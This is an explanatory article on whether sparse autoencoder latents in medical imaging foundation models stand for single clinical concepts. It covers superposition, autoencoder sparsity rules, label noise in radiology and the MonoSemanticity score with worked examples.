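# Monosemanticity of sparse autoencoder latents in medical image models

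## What it would mean for one unit to stand for one concept

A unit, one of the small numerical components of a neural network, is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and to no other. Such a unit could be given a plain name. In medical imaging, a concept is a visual property that a trained person can recognise and name, such as a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), a kidney, a pacemaker or a type of gland in a biopsy. If every unit of a model stood for one such concept, a radiologist could see which findings had contributed to the model's output. But the units that ordinary training produces often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have tried to extract more monosemantic units from trained models, or to assign concepts to units from the start.

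### From a scan to an embedding

An image model combines pixel values through successive layers to produce an embedding, a vector of fixed length that summarises the image or a patch of it. Similar images tend to get vectors that point in similar directions, and a small additional network can use the vector alone to classify a scan or find others like it. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, whose embeddings people reuse for many such tasks. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used two foundation models to compute embeddings for 909,873 CT and MRI slices. BiomedParse, a biomedical model, produced 1,536 numbers per slice, and DINOv3, a general-purpose model, produced 1,024. Both models took each slice as a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image, so they reduced about a million pixels to a thousand or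 so numbers.

A neuron is one coordinate of such a vector, or of a layer inside the model. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the images that give it its highest values and look for what they have in common. Sometimes they have nothing in common. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cellphones and rulers. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), whose data include photographs of skin lesions, measures polysemanticity by sorting a neuron's example images into two clusters, adding up the embeddings within each cluster, and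 checking how much the directions of the two sums differ.

### Three concepts on two neurons

The best-known explanation for mixed neurons is superposition, the storage of more concepts than there are neurons, as overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its standard form. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a small worked example that places the colours red, green and blue on two neurons. With the same numbers, an effusion on a chest X-ray could have the direction (1, 0), a pacemaker (−1/2, √3/2) and a rib fracture (−1/2, −√3/2), which are evenly spaced. Multiplying the embedding by a concept's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results gives the readout for that concept.

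| Image contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Read-out: effusion | Read-out: pacemaker | Read-out: fracture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Pacemaker | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Fracture | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Effusion and pacemaker | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither neuron stands for a single concept. Neuron 1 responds to all three, and neuron 2 goes up for a pacemaker and down for a fracture. The concepts can still be recovered when one or two of them are present, because a network that discards the negative read-outs then gets the right answer. When all three are present at equal strength, the vector is zero, the same as for an image with none of them. Strength also becomes ambiguous, since a faint effusion at one third of full strength gives the same vector as a full effusion with a pacemaker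 and a fracture at two thirds each. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that the read-out is unique only if we assume that at most two concepts occur together.

Superposition therefore helps only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most images. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger spaces, many more directions can coexist with little overlap. For three directions in two dimensions, the largest overlap between any pair is at least 0.5. For 8,192 directions in 1,024 dimensions, this lower bound falls to about 0.03.

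Neurons that respond to several concepts do not prove superposition, though. Two neurons can represent two concepts without interference along the perpendicular directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), yet both neurons respond to both concepts. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this misalignment as one of three ways to get mixed neurons without superposition. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists superposition among the field's core hypotheses, but Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputes it outright for Inception v1. Ordinary changes to the architecture, with the same network size and training data, made 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none. Smaller versions of the network had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars of every kind, rather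 than for mixtures of unrelated ones.

Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and it bears only indirectly on medical embeddings. Elhage and colleagues point out that concepts are more likely to line up with coordinates in inner layers that apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately. This reason doesn't apply to the running vector that passes through a transformer, the type of network behind DINOv3. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the next layer to match, and get an equivalent model with different coordinates. So the coordinates of an embedding may well be mixtures of concepts even if Cammarata is right about neurons elsewhere.

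Two remedies recur in the medical literature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild an embedding from a few active units out of a large set. Each unit, called a latent, has an activation for every image and a fixed direction in embedding space, and no one specifies its meaning in advance. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), by contrast, the designers choose the concepts. The model first predicts these concepts and then derives its answer, such as a diagnosis, only from those predictions.

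### One concept per latent, one latent per concept

Ideally, latents would match concepts one to one. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) split this into two requirements. Each latent should have one concept (monosemanticity), and each concept should have one latent, which they call non-redundancy. They tested language models, but the same reasoning applies to images. Four hypothetical sets of latents for the same three concepts show that the requirements are independent.

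| Latents, with what activates each | One concept per latent | One latent per concept |
|---|---|---|
| A: effusion. B: pacemaker. C: fracture | Yes | Yes |
| A: effusion. B: effusion. C: pacemaker. D: fracture | Yes | No |
| A: effusion or pacemaker. B: fracture | No | Yes |
| A: effusion or pacemaker. B: effusion. C: fracture | No | No |

If two latents, A and B, both represent effusion, a reader who sees A active can safely conclude that the model has detected an effusion. But setting A to zero is an unreliable test of whether a diagnosis depends on effusion, because B still carries the information and the diagnosis may not change. If one latent responds to both effusions and pacemakers, setting it to zero does remove the effusion information, along with the pacemaker information, but a reader who sees it active cannot tell which of the two is in the image.

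Real dictionaries (sets of latents) are less tidy than the table. In models that outline brain tumours on MRI, *Med-SegLens* (2026) reports several latents for each tumour or anatomical class, which differ by location, shape, scale and depth in the brain. A concept can also lack its own latent even when no latent is mixed. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bird's "striped belly", which may be split into one latent for stripes and another for the belly region. Neither matches the attribute well, though together they capture it.

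The number of latents affects both demands. Zhang and Wang reason that a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts must leave out some concepts or have some latents represent more than one. A dictionary with more latents than concepts must leave some latents unused or have several represent the same concept. Applying this reasoning requires knowing how many concepts there are.

### The level of detail

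A radiologist may call the same white patch on a chest X-ray an opacity, a consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) or a right upper lobe consolidation. All three are concepts in the sense used here, and each category includes the next.

A latent that is active on every opacity, whatever its cause, is monosemantic if the list of concepts has only "opacity", but it mixes concepts if the list separates consolidation, edema and masses. Similarly, a latent for consolidation in the right upper lobe and another for consolidation in the left lower lobe are duplicates if the list has only "consolidation", but distinct if it names the lobes. A coarser list can therefore make fewer latents count as mixed and more count as duplicates, even though the model hasn't changed. For this reason, Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.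 Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also concede in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that the label "monosemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

Whether a unit stands for one concept can also depend on whether one examines its inputs or its effect on the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a language-model neuron that promotes the word "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, even though the inputs are unrelated.

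Medicine has no agreed level of detail for deciding what counts as one concept. Li, Pehrson and colleagues (2022), in *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, had six radiologists label 100 chest X-rays using a hierarchy of terms. The two novices each used the broad label "decreased translucency" in 31 to 51 cases and the more specific "infectious infiltrate" in at most two. The two most experienced readers never used the broad label and each chose the specific one in 13 to 30 cases. Public label sets also vary, with Li and colleagues counting more than 180 labels in PadChest and between 10 and 14 in the schemes of CheXpert and Qure.ai.

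Readers of chest X-rays also tend to agree less on finer terms. Navuluri, Kipchirchir and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician and radiologist chest radiography interpretation variability in a high-TB-burden setting*, compared three independent readings of 240 chest X-rays from a Kenyan hospital. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.51 on whether an infiltrate was present and 0.25 on its type. In *Deep learning, computer-aided radiography reading for tuberculosis*, two radiologists reached 0.48 on "opacity" and 0.31 on "consolidation", although with only 60 films the margins of error overlap widely. The labels used to test whether a latent means "right upper lobe consolidation" are therefore likely to be less reliable than those used to test whether it means "opacity".

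### What is particular to medical images

Findings in medical images often occur together. In 223,414 radiographs from CheXpert, with uncertain labels counted as positive, *C²A* (2026) finds atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) in 64% of the studies that show consolidation, and pleural effusion in 51% of those that show edema. A latent that responded only to effusions would be active on about half of the edema images, and a comparison with the edema labels could make it look like a partial edema latent. Klotz and colleagues warn that a latent can correlate with an attribute through co-occurrence or background cues without encoding it. Co-occurring findings also make superposition less effective, because it works best when few concepts are present at once.

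Medical images of one kind also look so alike that the images activating a latent may resemble each other only because they are all, for example, frontal chest X-rays. *DuoJEPA* (2026) checked for repeated images by comparing 518 test radiographs with 186,201 others at thumbnail size. It found no repeats, but the closest match between different images had a correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.998 or more for the same image saved in two formats. Much of the diagnostic content lies in subtle texture and shape, which a model's embedding does not always preserve. *MediConfusion* (2024) assembles pairs of medical images that lie close together in the embedding space of the model BiomedCLIP, and the paired images are also highly similar in the embeddings of two other image encoders.

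Labels could help show whether a latent tracks a particular finding, but they are scarce. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) tabulates six chest X-ray collections. In five of them, 1 to 7% of the images are positive for consolidation, and the sixth has no label for it. Three of the six have no label for lung opacity. When a finding has no label, a latent that tracks it faithfully can appear to track nothing.

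Existing labels are noisy. In *CheXthought* (2026), new readers of chest X-rays that already had reports mentioned 82.5% of the effusions in those reports but only 41.9% of the consolidations. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* measured agreement between individual radiologists on 1,100 radiographs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.51 for both enlarged heart and fractures, 0.23 for edema and 0.18 for nodules. Some of the disagreement came from missed findings and some from different thresholds for calling a finding present. Even a flawless edema latent would score poorly against labels like these, and the score alone would not show whether the errors came from the latent or the labels.

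### When a clinician reads the name

Clinicians identify latents by their names. Wesp and colleagues observe that physicians have to justify decisions, detect failures and document their reasoning, and a line such as "pleural effusion: high" beside a prediction seems to help with all three. But if the latent behind that line also responds to pacemakers, a clinician viewing an image with both could see the effusion, find the explanation sound and accept a prediction that may have rested on the pacemaker. Duplicate latents can also falsely reassure clinicians, because the displayed effusion latent may be inactive while another one, lower in the list or unnamed, drives the prediction.

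A latent's name doesn't show whether the latent stands for one concept. *MedConcept* (2026), a method for medical models that link images and text, uses a dictionary with exactly as many latents as there are terms in a list of medical concepts, and automatically gives each latent the term whose text embedding matches it best. This procedure gives every latent exactly one name, and would do so even for a latent that responds to both effusions and pacemakers.

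## How a sparse autoencoder turns an image embedding into latents

A sparse autoencoder has a single hidden layer, whose units are called latents. For any one embedding, nearly all of the latents' activations are zero. Training the autoencoder doesn't change the image model. Wesp and colleagues, for instance, computed all their embeddings first and then trained only the autoencoder on the stored vectors. Sparse autoencoders are based on sparse dictionary learning, which goes back to work on natural images and the visual cortex in the 1990s. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to a small language model, and most medical versions keep that paper's basic design.

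### From embedding to activations and back

Let x be an embedding of d numbers and n the number of latents. The autoencoder has an encoder matrix E, a decoder matrix D and two lists of learned offsets, b and c. It processes each embedding in five steps.

1. Subtract the bias b from x. This removes what the embeddings have in common, so that the latents only need to account for the differences.
2. Multiply the result by E and add c. This gives each latent a read-out, computed with the latent's own row of E.
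3. Apply a rule σ that sets most read-outs to zero. The numbers left over are the activations z.
4. Multiply each activation by its latent's direction, which is a column of D, add up the results and add b back. The sum is the rebuilt embedding x̂.
5. Compare x̂ with x.

As formulas, the encoder, the decoder and the loss are:

z = σ(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term of the loss L is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the two vectors. The second is a penalty S on activity, weighted by λ. Training repeatedly adjusts E, D, b and c to lower the average loss over many embeddings. Some versions omit the subtraction in the first step, and some have no penalty because their rule σ already limits the number of active latents.

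In a small example, the embedding is (1.0, 0.8), where the first coordinate stands for effusion and the second for a pacemaker. Both offsets are zero, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, and only one of three candidate latents can be active.

| Latent direction | Activation | Rebuilt embedding | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), effusion | 1.00 | (1.0, 0) | 0.64 |
| (0, 1), pacemaker | 0.80 | (0, 0.8) | 1.00 |
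| (0.707, 0.707), both | 1.27 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.02 |

The diagonal latent activates much more strongly and leaves a much smaller error than the alternatives, although it stands for a combination of two concepts. The rebuilt embedding no longer shows that the effusion was the stronger of the two. Whether training produces such a latent depends on how often the two concepts occur together.

When two latents can be active, more than one pair can rebuild the embedding exactly. The effusion and pacemaker latents do, but so do the diagonal latent at 1.13 and the effusion latent at 0.20. The simple encoder used here would pick the two highest read-outs, 1.27 for the diagonal latent and 1.00 for the effusion latent, and rebuild (1.9, 0.9), because both read-outs include the same effusion. Training can reduce this double counting by changing the encoder's weights or by moving the latents' directions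 apart.

### Ways of keeping activations few

The oldest rule still in use is ReLU, which sets negative read-outs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU alone leaves many latents active, so the loss also includes an L1 penalty, the sum of all activations. Penalizing the number of active latents would match the goal better, but that number doesn't change when an activation changes slightly, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

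The L1 penalty grows with the size of the activations as well as their number, so it makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. In the example, with λ at 0.2, the diagonal latent's loss is lowest at an activation of 1.17 instead of 1.27, and the squared error rises from 0.02 to 0.03. Training can also lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, since halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction gives the same rebuilt embedding at half the penalty. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing each direction's length at one. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, instead multiplied each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. To limit shrinkage in their chest X-ray autoencoder, they also used a gated encoder, in which one part selects the active latents, another estimates their strength, and the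 penalty applies only to the selecting part.

TopK drops the penalty and keeps the k largest read-outs for each embedding. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found that TopK rebuilt language-model vectors more accurately than ReLU with an L1 penalty at the same number of active latents. TopK also removes the need to search for a good λ, but it gives every image the same number of active latents, whether it is a normal chest X-ray or one with many tubes and findings.

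BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of B embeddings, keeping the B × k largest read-outs regardless of which embeddings they come from. In a language-model test in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), some inputs activated a single latent and others more than 80. Suppose a second image in the example's batch has the embedding (0.2, 0.1). With k at 1, BatchTopK keeps two read-outs, both from the first image, so the second image has no active latents. An image's latents should not depend on which other images share its batch, so after training a fixed threshold replaces the batch-wide limit. The threshold is the average, over many batches, of the smallest activation kept.

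JumpReLU uses thresholds from the start and learns a separate one for each latent. Read-outs below the threshold become zero, and those above it pass through unchanged. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains the advantage with a latent whose read-out is low, but not always negative, when its concept is absent. ReLU lets the positive read-outs through as weak false positives. Lowering the offset c removes them, but it also lowers every genuine activation by the same amount, as the example's three read-outs show.

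| Rule | Effusion (read-out 1.00) | Pacemaker (read-out 0.80) | Both (read-out 1.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| ReLU, offset lowered by 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.37 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.9 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.27 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.27 |

JumpReLU penalizes the actual count of active latents. The count has no usable slope, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the read-outs very close to a threshold to estimate the effect of moving it. This method requires more tuning, because researchers cannot set the number of active latents directly and have to try several values of λ. With any threshold, a faint finding can leave its latent at zero even though the embedding contains some of that latent's direction.

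The Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the other part of the loss, the comparison between x and x̂, and works with any of these rules. It arranges the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to rebuild the embedding on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. For their largest dictionaries, Wesp and colleagues used groups of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents. If x̂₁₂₈ is the embedding rebuilt from the first 128 latents alone, their loss is:

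L = ¼ (‖x − x̂₁₂₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₅₁₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₈₁₉₂‖²)

The first 128 latents count in all four terms and cannot rely on narrower latents later in the list, so they have to cover what many images share. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the method to stop specific latents from taking over cases that belong to general ones, and accepted a slightly larger reconstruction error in return. The medical latents show the intended order. For BiomedParse, the median latent in Wesp and colleagues' first group was active on roughly 40,000 images, compared with 1,200 in the last group. For DINOv3, the figures were about 17,000 and 152.

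However, a latent can be general without being pure. If the first group in the small example contained only one latent, the diagonal latent would again give the lowest error for that embedding.

### Dictionary width and dead latents

The expansion factor is the number of latents divided by the length of the embedding. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also set dictionary width as a multiple of the input's length. Researchers make the factor larger than one because of superposition, but they choose its size by trial and error. Bricken and colleagues tried factors from 1 to 256.

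Wider dictionaries usually rebuild embeddings more accurately, partly because they offer more directions to choose from, but they also cost more to examine. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) compared factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16 for MAIRA-2, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*. The widest dictionary rebuilt the model's vectors best, but they chose a factor of 4, in part because they had to pay for a language model to describe every latent.

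Some latents in a dictionary may be dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Latents that stay inactive during training contribute nothing to the rebuilt embedding, so training can't use the error to improve them, and they tend to stay inactive. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. The team reduced the share to 7%, even in a dictionary of 16 million latents, by starting training with the encoder as a transposed copy of the decoder and adding a small loss that trains dead latents to predict whatever the active ones failed to rebuild. Bricken and colleagues had instead periodically reset dead latents to match inputs that the autoencoder rebuilt badly.

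The cut-off between dead and rare latents is a convention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of counting a latent as dead if it activates on fewer than 0.01% of inputs, and says the cut-off should vary with the setting. By that standard, a latent that activated on every scan with a particular finding, and on no others, would count as dead if the finding appeared in one of every 20,000 scans. In tests on artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found that many apparently dead latents in BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries still activated occasionally. There were more of these latents when only about 15 latents could be active at once.

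### One vector per image or one per patch

A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and computes a vector for each. Many vision transformers also compute a class token, a vector that summarises the whole image. Researchers choose which of these vectors to give the autoencoder, and that choice determines what its latents can represent.

Abdulaal and colleagues used the class token of each chest X-ray, and Wesp and colleagues used one embedding per CT or MRI slice. Latents learned from these vectors can represent whole-image properties such as the imaging plane, the body region or the size of the heart relative to the chest, but their activations don't show where in the image a finding lies. A latent can represent a small nodule only if the image model kept some information about it in the vector. Using one embedding per slice also excludes anything visible only across neighbouring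 slices.

Patch vectors can be used to locate where in an image a latent is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on patch vectors from models of everyday photographs and highlighted the patches where each latent was active. They also edited a latent's activation in the patch vectors and observed the effect on the model's output. After each edit, they added back the original reconstruction error so that only the edited latent changed. *Med-SegLens* displays latents from tumour segmentation models as heatmaps over the brain.

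A highlighted patch is not always the only source of the activation, because patches in a vision transformer exchange information at every layer. A patch's vector can therefore reflect tissue elsewhere in the image. In pathology, "patch" often means a tile cut from a much larger slide, which the model processes as a separate image. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) computes its embeddings from individual tiles, so latents trained on those embeddings can respond to cells and glands within the tile but not to the arrangement of tissue beyond its edges.

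A diagnosis usually concerns the whole sample, so patch activations have to be combined. To predict relapse of prostate cancer, *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) averaged each latent's activation over all patches of a tissue spot. Averaging discards how the activation is distributed across patches. A latent with an activation of 1 in four patches out of a hundred and 0 in the rest has the same average, 0.04, as one with an activation of 0.04 in every patch, although the first might mark a small focus of tumour and the second a difference in staining.

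Bouzid and colleagues faced a similar choice with MAIRA-2, which represents each X-ray as 1,369 vectors in sequence, with text before or after them. To avoid having to interpret an incomplete image, they kept only the last vector of each image, along with the text vectors. The dictionary's latents can therefore represent wording and reporting style as well as findings.

| Work | What each vector represents | Embedding length | Latents | Expansion factor | Sparsity rule |
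|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wesp and colleagues, DINOv3 | CT or MRI slice | 1,024 | 8,192 | 8 | BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| Wesp and colleagues, BiomedParse | CT or MRI slice | 1,536 | 8,192 | 5.3 | BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| Bouzid and colleagues | Chest X-ray or piece of text | 4,096 | 16,384 | 4 | BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| Witte and colleagues | Tissue patch | 768 | 3,840 | 5 | ReLU with L1 |
| *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* | Tissue patch | Differs by model | 8 × length | 8 | BatchTopK |

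These differences make results hard to compare across studies. *Glyph* (2026) combines TopK with the Matryoshka loss on clinical embeddings. It also rescales each latent by its mean and standard deviation at one hospital site, so that activations from different data sources share a scale.

### Good rebuilding and human concepts

The loss is lower when the autoencoder rebuilds the embedding accurately from few or weak activations. It contains no labels, names or radiologists' judgements, and no term that measures whether a latent matches a human concept. Training may still produce latents that match concepts, because if an embedding is a sum of a few concept directions, those directions are an efficient way to rebuild it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that, in the classical theory, training can recover the true directions if they overlap little. When they overlap strongly, several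 sparse combinations can give the same embedding, as in the example with the diagonal latent.

A sparse autoencoder can also achieve low error with few active latents without learning any concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every vector perfectly with one active latent by having a direction for each possible vector. A finite version for the CT and MRI data would have 909,873 latents, each pointing in the direction of one slice's embedding. It would have no error on those slices, but each latent would represent a single image rather than a concept. Less extreme dictionaries can also use fewer active latents by merging concepts. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a single latent for "red triangle" where separate ones for "red" and "triangle" would be more informative.

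Experiments also show that more accurate rebuilding does not necessarily make latents more interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU autoencoders rebuilt language-model vectors more accurately than gated autoencoders at the same sparsity, but manual and automated studies found the two types' latents about equally interpretable. Wesp and colleagues could rebuild even an untrained image model's embeddings fairly well. Klotz and colleagues conclude that neither an autoencoder's design nor its rebuilding quality is enough to establish that its latents match human concepts.

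The loss also doesn't determine a unique dictionary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half their latents. Frequent, clear latents tend to recur, while rare or context-specific ones vary, which is a concern for uncommon diseases. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same latents across runs either. Bricken and colleagues searched at length for a single, easily measured number for judging whether an autoencoder was working, but found none that satisfied them.

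## Judging a latent by how alike its activating images are

If a latent stands for one concept, the images that activate it should have something in common. The MonoSemanticity score, which Pach, Karthik and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measures how similar those images are on a scale from −1 to 1. It requires no labels, names or radiologist's time. A separate image model, called the comparison encoder here, embeds every image in a test set. The score is the average similarity between pairs of these embeddings, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent strongly.

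### From three images to a score

The calculation for one latent has four steps.

1. Rescale the latent's activations so that the lowest in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
2. For each pair of images, multiply the two rescaled activations. The product is the pair's weight.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of the pair's embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
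4. Multiply each similarity by its weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights.

With a for the rescaled activations and s for the similarities, the score is:

MS = Σ aᵢaⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a latent is active on only three images in a test set, with activations of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. Images 1 and 2 show effusions and image 3 shows a pacemaker. Pairs that include an inactive image have zero weight.

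| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.720 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.024 |
| Sum | 0.98 | | 0.764 |

The score is 0.764 / 0.98, or 0.78. This is higher than the plain average of the three similarities, 0.47, because the weakly active pacemaker image has little influence on the score.

The formula in an earlier preprint of the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. That would give 0.25 for these three images, and every inactive image added to the test set would lower the result. A latent active on a small share of the images would always score close to 0, yet the preprint reports scores of 1.00. The conference version divides by the summed weights. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the score to satellite data, does the same and takes its formula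 from the released code.

A test set of 50,000 images contains 1.25 billion pairs, but there is no need to compare them one by one. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, derived an exact shortcut that goes through the images once. It scales the comparison embeddings to length one and keeps three running totals for each latent: the activations (u), the squared activations (v) and the embeddings multiplied by their activations (w, a vector). The score is then:

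MS = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v)

In the example, u is 1.9, v is 1.65 and ‖w‖² is 3.178, which again gives 0.78. For 65,536 images, the shortcut cut the computing time from 1,516 seconds to 1.2 seconds.

### Scores with and without a sparse autoencoder

Pach and colleagues tested the score on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, using everyday photographs from ImageNet. They trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on five of CLIP's layers, with about 20 active latents per image, and used DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, as the comparison encoder. The best of CLIP's own neurons scored 0.01 in every layer, while the best autoencoder latent scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer, autoencoder type and dictionary width. Three other image models showed similar gains.

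The average latent scored much lower than the best one, as the results for CLIP's last layer show.

| Expansion factor | Best latent, BatchTopK | Best latent, Matryoshka | Average, BatchTopK | Average, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
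| 16 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

At an expansion factor of 1, where the dictionary has as many latents as the layer has neurons, about 90% of the latents outscored the original neurons. The gain therefore doesn't depend on extra width. Beyond a factor of 4, the share of high-scoring latents falls, although their number keeps growing because the dictionary is so much larger. The best score is a poor basis for choosing a width, since a dictionary with more latents has more chances to contain a very high-scoring one.

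The neurons' score of 0.01 is close to the average similarity of the whole test set, which *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* calls the uniform level. This is because a neuron in an ordinary embedding has some value for every image, and after rescaling most of these values lie well above 0, so nearly all pairs of images count toward the score.

A hypothetical neuron has a rescaled activation of 1.0 on the 1% of images that show an effusion and 0.5 on all the others. The similarity is 0.9 between two effusion images and 0.01 for any other pair. The effusion pairs carry only 0.04% of the total weight, so the neuron scores 0.01, even though the images that activate it most strongly all show the same finding. A latent with the same peak and zeros elsewhere scores 0.9. Part of the jump from 0.01 therefore comes from the zeros themselves. This fits the satellite study's result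 that autoencoders with random, untrained directions reached much of the trained score.

Allowing fewer active latents raised the scores further, but at a cost in reconstruction.

| Active latents per image | Variance rebuilt | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3% | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 60.6% | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 66.8% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 74.9% | 0.07 | 0.69 |

With one active latent per image, the autoencoder does little more than sort images into groups. The groups look fairly uniform, but the reconstruction loses more than two thirds of the variance in the embeddings. Pach and colleagues chose 20 active latents per image as a compromise.

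### What the user study asked

To check the score against human perception, Pach and colleagues ran a study with 71 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each of the 1,000 questions showed two grids, each containing the 16 training images that most strongly activated one latent or one original neuron. The question was "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question, and the study used the majority answer.

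The majority chose the higher-scoring unit in 82.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose to 100% for the 63 pairs whose scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9. (The main text of the preprint gives 79.0%, 55.7% and 93.5%.) People agreed with the score about as often when CLIP replaced DINOv2 as the comparison encoder. A large difference in score therefore usually corresponds to a difference that people can see, but a small one is weak evidence of one.

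However, participants only judged likeness, which is also what the score measures. They did not have to name the concept, count the concepts in a grid or decide whether either unit was monosemantic, and they had to choose a grid even if both were mixed. The participants were not clinicians and the images were not medical. Two grids of chest X-rays might both look uniform to them, even if a radiologist could see effusions in one and a mixture of findings in the other.

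The grids also left out images that activated the latent more weakly. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues looked at images from the top, middle and bottom of each latent's range and found many latents that were consistent only at the top. One responded most strongly to surgeons and operating rooms, but more weakly to images of shoes, X-rays and soccer. The score counts such images, though with less weight, so it can pick up some mixing that the participants could not have noticed.

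A high score doesn't guarantee a precise effect on a model's output either. When Pach and colleagues increased a latent for golden retrievers inside LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, the output could mention any kind of dog. They suggest the language part of LLaVA may not distinguish breeds as finely as the image part.

### Which images the comparison encoder treats as alike

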